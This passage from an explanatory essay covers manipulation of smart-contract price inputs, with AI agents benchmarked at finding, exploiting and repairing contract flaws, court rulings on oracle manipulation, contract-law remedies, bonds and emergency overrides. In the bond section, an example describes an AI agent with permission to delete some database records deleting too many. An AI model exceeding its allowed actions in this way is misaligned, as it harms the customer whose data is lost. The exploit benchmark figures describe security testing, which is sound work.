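A counterparty can also look for copies of old mistakes. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two tokens, Utopia and FFIST, that shared a faulty function. An attacker exploited it in Utopia, and the same attack hit FFIST seven hours later. The paper's tool compares new code with a library of functions from past attacks. It found 204 of 207 incidents with 38 false alarms, but the library already contained the patterns being tested. In a harder test, which removed each target and its close copies from the library, the tool found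 14 of 17.

Even those 17 resembled an older attack, so the result is little evidence of how well DeFiScreener handles new methods. DeFiScreener also stops wherever a contract calls code in another project. Tracing an input often means following such a call, as it did from Bonzo Lend to Supra's faulty signature check.

### AI models as auditors

In this comparison, GPTScan and PMDetector ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, and used them only to judge candidates that simpler programs had selected. AI agents can instead explore a contract themselves. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to past blockchain states and tested them on contracts from 541 real attacks, 23 per cent of which involved price manipulation.

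The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 37.5 per cent at detection. It named the right function in 50.8 per cent of cases and the right type of flaw in 56.4 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.8 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, so current agents would probably do better. But all the attacks are public, and the models' training data may have included accounts of some of them.

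In another test, Huang and colleagues told the agents which function was faulty and asked them to exploit it on a private copy of the blockchain. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 43.7 per cent over 200 cases and made $57.4 million in simulated profit, at a cost of $2.39 per case. This helps an auditor because a working attack proves that somebody can control the input, which the older tools often fail to check, though a failed search proves much less. Because a search costs so little, B should expect strangers to look for weaknesses in the contract too.

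The agents were worse at repairs, where the best score was 24.5 per cent, from Codex with GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes blocked the attack in 98.9 per cent of cases, but they blocked it and let all the legitimate transactions through in only 1.1 per cent. An auditor testing a new safeguard should therefore replay ordinary transactions as well as the attack.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes EVMBench, a test of agents on 120 flaws from 40 Code4rena projects. The main difficulty in that test was reported to be finding flaws, not repairing or exploiting them. This differs from the conclusion of Huang and colleagues, which may be partly because the two tests judge repairs differently. EVMBench runs the project's own tests, whereas Huang and colleagues replay real transactions, which a careless change is more likely to break.

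Agents could do much of the work of listing inputs, tracing them and simulating trades. But they cannot read A's private agreements, so the total gain calculated in the fifth step is still a minimum.

### What can change after signing

Suppose B accepts the all-or-nothing promise with a 30-minute average. At $0.70, A would have to lose $6.7 million to escape, and B has found $1.5 million that A would gain by escaping. The promise is therefore safe unless A has more than $5.2 million of hidden gains. B cannot rule these out, because A may have unlinked accounts or private bets.

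A may also have side agreements that lower the cost of manipulation. A validator might agree to let A build two blocks in a row, or a large supplier of the pool might agree to withdraw at a time that suits A. B can ask A to declare its holdings and agreements. A false declaration may give B a legal claim later, but it does not stop the contract from returning the deposit.

The pool can shrink without any bad intent. If an associate of A had secretly supplied 60 per cent of the pool's reserves and withdrew them before noon, the cost of escaping would fall from $6.7 million to about $2.7 million. If other suppliers then left, the promise would stop binding once the pool's dollar side fell below about $2.2 million. B could not detect this by checking the contract's code, because the code would not change.

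*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* points out that attackers watch liquidity, the timing of oracle updates and the delays before new settings take effect, and wait for a good moment. Zhang and colleagues found one attack program that was on the blockchain for 110 days before its owner used it to take about $1.1 million.

B therefore needs to repeat the fourth and fifth steps for as long as the contract runs, using the pool's current reserves and the other contracts that now read it. B should also watch for changes in administrators' settings, upgradeable code, the reporters behind a feed and the share of blocks that any one validator produces. It does not need to recheck code that nobody can change.

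Monitoring helps only if B can act on what it finds. The contract could require A to post a larger bond if the pool's dollar side stays below $4 million for an hour, or it could switch to a backup feed. The parties have to agree on these terms before signing, since A would have no reason to accept them afterwards. They also have to audit the new condition, because B could trigger it by withdrawing its own reserves from the pool.

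## What can be done after an input has been manipulated

Suppose B signs the original contract, A pushes the pool's price to $0.80 at noon, and the code returns A's deposit. The code has finished running, so B can recover the $1 million only by means outside it. The law is the most obvious option, but in the best-known criminal case, a judge threw out the jury's guilty verdict even though he agreed that the defendant had manipulated the price.

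### The Mango Markets prosecution

Avraham Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million from Mango Markets after driving up the price of its MNGO token. He called this a legal and highly profitable trading strategy. Federal prosecutors charged him in January 2023, and the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2023), sued him the same day in its first case about oracle manipulation on a decentralized exchange. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

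Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. They had to show that an essential part of the crime took place in their New York district, but Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* describes the two links to New York prosecutors offered. An exchange Eisenberg used had a vendor with staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge found that neither was an essential part of the crime. The venue ruling did not clear Eisenberg of manipulation, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute those charges again.

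The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the victim's decision. Mango had no terms of service, no rule against manipulation and no stated duty to repay. It had only a function labelled "borrow", and DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that the judge wrote that the label could just as well have been "access collateral". Prosecutors argued that anyone who used the function implied that their collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

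On this reasoning, a collateralized loan can work as a commitment without being a legal promise. A borrower who doesn't repay can lose the collateral, but may have no legal duty to repay unless some text creates one.

Lawyers differ on what decided the point. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* emphasizes the missing rules, while another law firm, WeirFoulds, emphasizes that the contract was automated, so no false statement could have influenced it. Written rules in a new agreement would fix the first problem, but they would do less to support a fraud charge if nobody can deceive a program that checks everything for itself. WilmerHale also points out that Mango's code did not make Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges lawful, since the court judged those by their effect on the wider market.

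Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they argued that the word "borrow" itself conveys an intent to repay. Mango's user guide also told borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero. The prosecutors said the program was no different from the software banks use to approve loans, and that people could pause or change it, as happened after the attack.

The company Mango Labs also sued Eisenberg for $47 million. His lawyers replied that a vote by Mango's token holders had already settled the matter. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*, the dispute depends on whether such a vote is legally binding.

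### False statements and market rules

In November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, on similar grounds, a year after a jury failed to agree. Their case concerned the ordering of transactions rather than an oracle. Prosecutors said that in April 2023 the brothers lured trading bots on Ethereum into a trap and took $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting a bug in software that most validators use. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Clarke found no material misrepresentation and noted that the trades were not on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral.

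The MIT MEV case also involved false data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the falsified fields in a block's header did not change the behavior of the relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. The forged prices at Bonzo Lend and Ostium, however, determined what the code paid out. Prosecutors may therefore find forged-price cases easier than Mango, where the oracle reported prices at which people had really traded.

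Benchmark cases are difficult in traditional markets too. WilmerHale recounts the prosecution of Mark Johnson, who ran currency trading at a large bank. The bank had agreed to sell a client about £2.25 billion at the 3pm benchmark rate, so it gained if the pound was expensive then. It bought £1.2 billion in the six minutes before 3pm, the pound reached its highest price of the day at 3pm, and the bank made about $7 million. A jury convicted Johnson in 2017, but an appeals court later overturned the conviction because the Supreme Court had rejected the theory of fraud behind it. The bank also had to buy pounds to deliver them, and it is hard to distinguish legitimate preparation from manipulation.

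Regulators have an easier task where a market has rules. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) describes a July 2026 settlement with a former congressman charged with trading on an event he controlled. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profit, pay an equal penalty and stop trading for three years. This is a mild deterrent because, leaving the ban aside, someone who thought they had a less than even chance of getting caught would still expect to profit.

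### Preventing a condition

B can try to get its money back under the prevention doctrine, a long-standing rule of contract law for people who interfere with the conditions of their own agreements. This does not require a criminal conviction, or even proof that A lied. For example, a buyer might agree to purchase a house if a bank approves a mortgage, then regret the deal and never apply. The buyer cannot use the missing mortgage to get out of the purchase.

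Under Section 162 of the German Civil Code, a condition counts as fulfilled if the party who would lose by it prevents it in bad faith, and as unfulfilled if the party who would gain by it brings it about in bad faith. A court applying this rule to A's purchase would treat the noon price as below $0.80, and A would owe the $1 million. If the token was instead really at $0.85 and B pushed the price down, B would have to return the money.

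Other legal systems reach similar results differently. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, excuses a condition if a party's breach contributed materially to its failure. In *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to treat a prevented condition as fulfilled. An English claimant must instead seek damages and prove a loss.

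The rule covers only wrongful interference, so A could argue that it bought tokens to hedge another position and that nothing in the contract forbade this, much as Johnson's bank had an honest reason to buy pounds. The interference must also have affected the outcome. If the token would have traded at $0.81 anyway, B lost nothing because of A's purchase. The rule doesn't make A responsible for a stranger who pushed the price up to protect their own contract.

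B must also find A. The rule does not change what the code has done, so B needs a named defendant, a court with power over that defendant, and assets to collect from. B may have none of these if A is an AI agent with an anonymous owner.

### What a written term should say

Two AI agents that want the protection of this rule need a written agreement alongside the code, and it should name the person or company responsible for each agent. The agreement also has to say that A's duty depends on the token's price in the wider market and that the pool's reading is only evidence of that price. If the parties instead agree that the code's output is final, a court may well enforce that agreement.

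The agreement must then define interference. A ban on trades intended to influence the reading would be hard to apply to an AI agent, whose reasons for a trade may be impossible to establish. A test based on what happened is easier. For example:

*If the noon reading differs by more than 2 per cent from the median price on three named exchanges, and a party or anyone under common control with it traded more than $50,000 of the token in the previous hour, that median replaces the reading.*

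A $50,000 purchase moves the price in the $10 million pool by about 1 per cent, so ordinary small trades do not trigger the clause, but A's purchase of about $690,000 clearly does. The clause would sometimes apply to an honest hedge, which does little harm because the clause only substitutes a better price. It would not cover trades through accounts that nobody can link to A, and the three exchanges need a separate audit.

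The contract could also require each owner to sign a statement at noon that it has not tried to influence the price. A false statement would supply the misrepresentation that the judge found missing in the Mango case. However, the Peraire-Bueno ruling suggests that the statement must affect what happens. The code should therefore return A's deposit only if A has signed, and pay B if A never signs.

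### A bond that pays the injured party

A lawsuit can take years, and the defendant may have spent the money by the end. A bond avoids that problem because the committing party sets the money aside in advance.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes such a system for damage done by AI agents. In its example, an agent with permission to delete some records in a customer's database deletes too many. Before the agent acts, its operator registers a contract that fixes what the agent may touch, how to repair the damage, which losses count, how to calculate the payment and what evidence to use. The operator or an outside guarantor locks a bond in a smart contract that neither operator nor customer can open alone.

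When something goes wrong, a repair program first restores what it can from a backup. It then issues a signed record of what remains lost, such as the number of missing rows and the hours of downtime. The payment is calculated from those figures using the agreed formula.

In tests on a database, this reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 percentage points compared with relying only on permissions and local repairs. A trusted company holding the bond would have done equally well, because the payment formula is the same. The blockchain version protects against a company that refuses to pay, suppresses a complaint or loses the records.

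The system would not cover A's contract as written. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude irreversible transfers, leaked data and damage to reputation, even if the parties limit the payout. A and B could keep the deposit locked for a day after noon, so that a disputed result can still be reversed, or they could use a bond with their own rules.

Those rules should limit what B receives to what B lost. Suppose A posts the $1.8 million bond from the audit and forfeits it to B if the pool's price was wrong, no matter who moved the price. With the token at $0.70, B could push the pool's price up to $0.80 itself for about $44,600. B would lose the $1 million payment but collect the $1.8 million bond, for a net gain of about $755,000. If the code instead pays B only its $1 million loss and destroys the rest of the bond, B has no reason to do this, and A still faces the full penalty.

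A must not be able to pledge the same money many times. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, the agent may take an action only if the bond covers all open claims plus the largest possible payment on that action. Otherwise, ten buyers could each rely on the same $1.8 million bond when it covers fewer than two of them.

### Who decides that manipulation occurred

A bond pays out only if something triggers it. Bindschaedler and colleagues let a claim succeed automatically if nobody challenges it within a set period, provided the evidence comes from the infrastructure provider or anyone can check it against public records. Evidence signed only by the operator's own software goes to arbitrators.

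The automatic route needs a challenger who expects to profit. Suppose the claimant stakes a bond b, a challenger must stake γb, and checking the claim costs c. A challenger who is right wins b, and one who is wrong loses γb. Challenging pays only if the chance of being right exceeds

(γ + c/b)/(1 + γ).

If both stakes are $1,000 and checking is free, a challenger can expect a profit only when the claim is more than 50 per cent likely to be false. If checking costs $500, that threshold rises to 75 per cent, and at $1,000 or more nobody has a financial reason to challenge even a claim that is certainly false. Obscure contracts are the most exposed to false claims, because an outsider has to learn how they work before checking anything.

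The arbitrators' decision is also an input, and the binding condition applies to it. The $1.8 million bond deters A only if A cannot buy the ruling. Suppose A could bribe arbitrators or buy votes to secure a favourable ruling for $300,000. A could then escape the $1 million payment for only $344,600, including the $44,600 for moving the price, and a larger bond would not change this. For the promise to bind, corrupting the ruling must cost A at least about $955,000. It must also cost B more than $1 million, or B could buy a finding of manipulation after an honest reading.

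Unlike the code, the arbitrators can compare the pool with other markets, trace who owned the accounts and ask for explanations. A also cannot influence them and reverse its position within a single transaction. The parties can stop adding checks once they have one stage that would cost more to corrupt than the total value that depends on its result. A panel of professional arbitrators with reputations to protect might meet that test for $1 million, but a token vote as concentrated as UMA's might not.

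### Emergency overrides

Operators often act faster than any arbitrator by pausing a contract, freezing an account or rewriting recent history. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify these powers by how much they stop:

| Scope | What the override affects | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Every application on a blockchain | The halt of BNB Chain after a $570 million exploit in 2022 |
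| Asset | One token, wherever people hold it | The issuer Tether's freezes of its dollar token |
| Protocol | One application | Balancer's automatic pause in November 2025 |
| Module | One function of an application | Compound's pauses of its price oracle in 2021 |
| Account | Particular addresses | The freeze of $162 million on the Sui blockchain after the Cetus attack |

They also distinguish between power held by a fixed group of keyholders, by a council with a limited mandate, and by the whole community through a vote. Keyholders can act quickly but have the most discretion, while a vote has more legitimacy but may come too late.

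Elem and Talmon compared this scheme with 705 recorded exploits. The time taken to contain an attack varied systematically with who held the power. Interventions aimed at single accounts or functions contained attacks about as often as those that stopped a whole application or network, and were slightly faster at the median. Because these comparisons are between real incidents, they may partly reflect which platforms choose which type of override. Still, they do not support the idea that an emergency power has to be broad to work.

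They estimate that such interventions could have addressed about $10 billion in losses from technical exploits between 2016 and 2026. This is the total at risk, not the amount that overrides saved. A few disasters make up much of it. Under a Pareto distribution with their estimated exponent of 1.33, the worst 1 per cent of incidents would account for about a third of all losses. An override that works only once in many years might therefore be worth having, but its average benefit is very hard to estimate from experience.

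Their model treats the concentration of power as a standing cost, which a platform bears even if nobody ever uses the override. They suggest that the size of this cost depends partly on how the community feels about intervention.

A pause would not help B with the original contract, because A can move the price and recover the deposit in one transaction. By the time anyone notices, the transaction is complete and somebody has to reverse its result. The operators of Cronos did this after the Tectonic attack, but rolling back a blockchain can also cancel honest transactions made since the attack.

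Some platforms try to avoid discretion by writing the emergency rule in advance. In a system called the Credible Layer, an application lists outcomes that should never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming open to liquidation in one transaction. The operator that orders transactions simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule. A similar rule could stop A from moving the pool sharply and triggering the noon reading in the same transaction. It would not stop A from trading shortly before noon, and the operator could still choose not to enforce it.

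### The power to cancel an honest outcome

Anyone who can cancel a manipulated result can also cancel an honest one. If A has that power, A has made no commitment. If a council has it, B must trust the council to recognize manipulation, act when it occurs and leave honest results alone.

An override can still make a weak promise stronger. Suppose the council reverses a manipulated reading 90 per cent of the time, and A then pays what it owed. A still has a 10 per cent chance of saving $1 million, worth $100,000, so spending $44,600 on manipulation is still worthwhile. If the council reverses more than about 95.5 per cent of manipulated readings, A does better to keep its promise. If the council also wrongly cancels 3 per cent of honest payments, the promise is worth $970,000 to B, which would have received nothing without the override.

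An override strengthens a commitment only if its holders are harder to corrupt than the input. If A can spend $200,000 to persuade or trick the council into cancelling an honest payment, the promise binds only up to that amount, however much it costs to move the price. In the $10 million pool, most reputable councils would be harder to corrupt than the price. If the contract read a price that cost $100 million to move, a few keyholders would probably be the easier target, as the signers were at Drift.

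The case against overrides is strongest for these deep markets, where the power adds a weakness and gives little protection. Elem and Talmon also draw on scholars of emergency powers in democracies, who warn that temporary powers tend to persist. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency since 1948. A council given powers for one kind of crisis may come to use them for others.

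However, refusing an override does not guarantee that none exists. After the 2016 theft from The DAO, the Ethereum community reorganized the blockchain itself. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchain networks, in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could have added that ability with fairly small changes. B may therefore be choosing between an override with written limits and one that people improvise during a crisis. In that case the written one is usually better, and B should list its holders among the contract's inputs.

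Limits on a council's power to intervene can remove much of the danger. A council could have the power to hold A's deposit for seven days and refer the dispute to arbitrators, but not to decide who gets the money. A would then gain only a week's delay by corrupting it. The power should also expire unless both parties renew it.

The power to cancel a commitment needs stricter limits for threats than for promises. If A promises to pay B, A can safely allow the promise to be cancelled when both agree, because B would never agree to cancel a payment it was owed. But if A threatens a price war and B undercuts it anyway, both firms would rather call the war off. If they could cancel the threat by agreement, B would know this in advance and have no reason to take the threat seriously.
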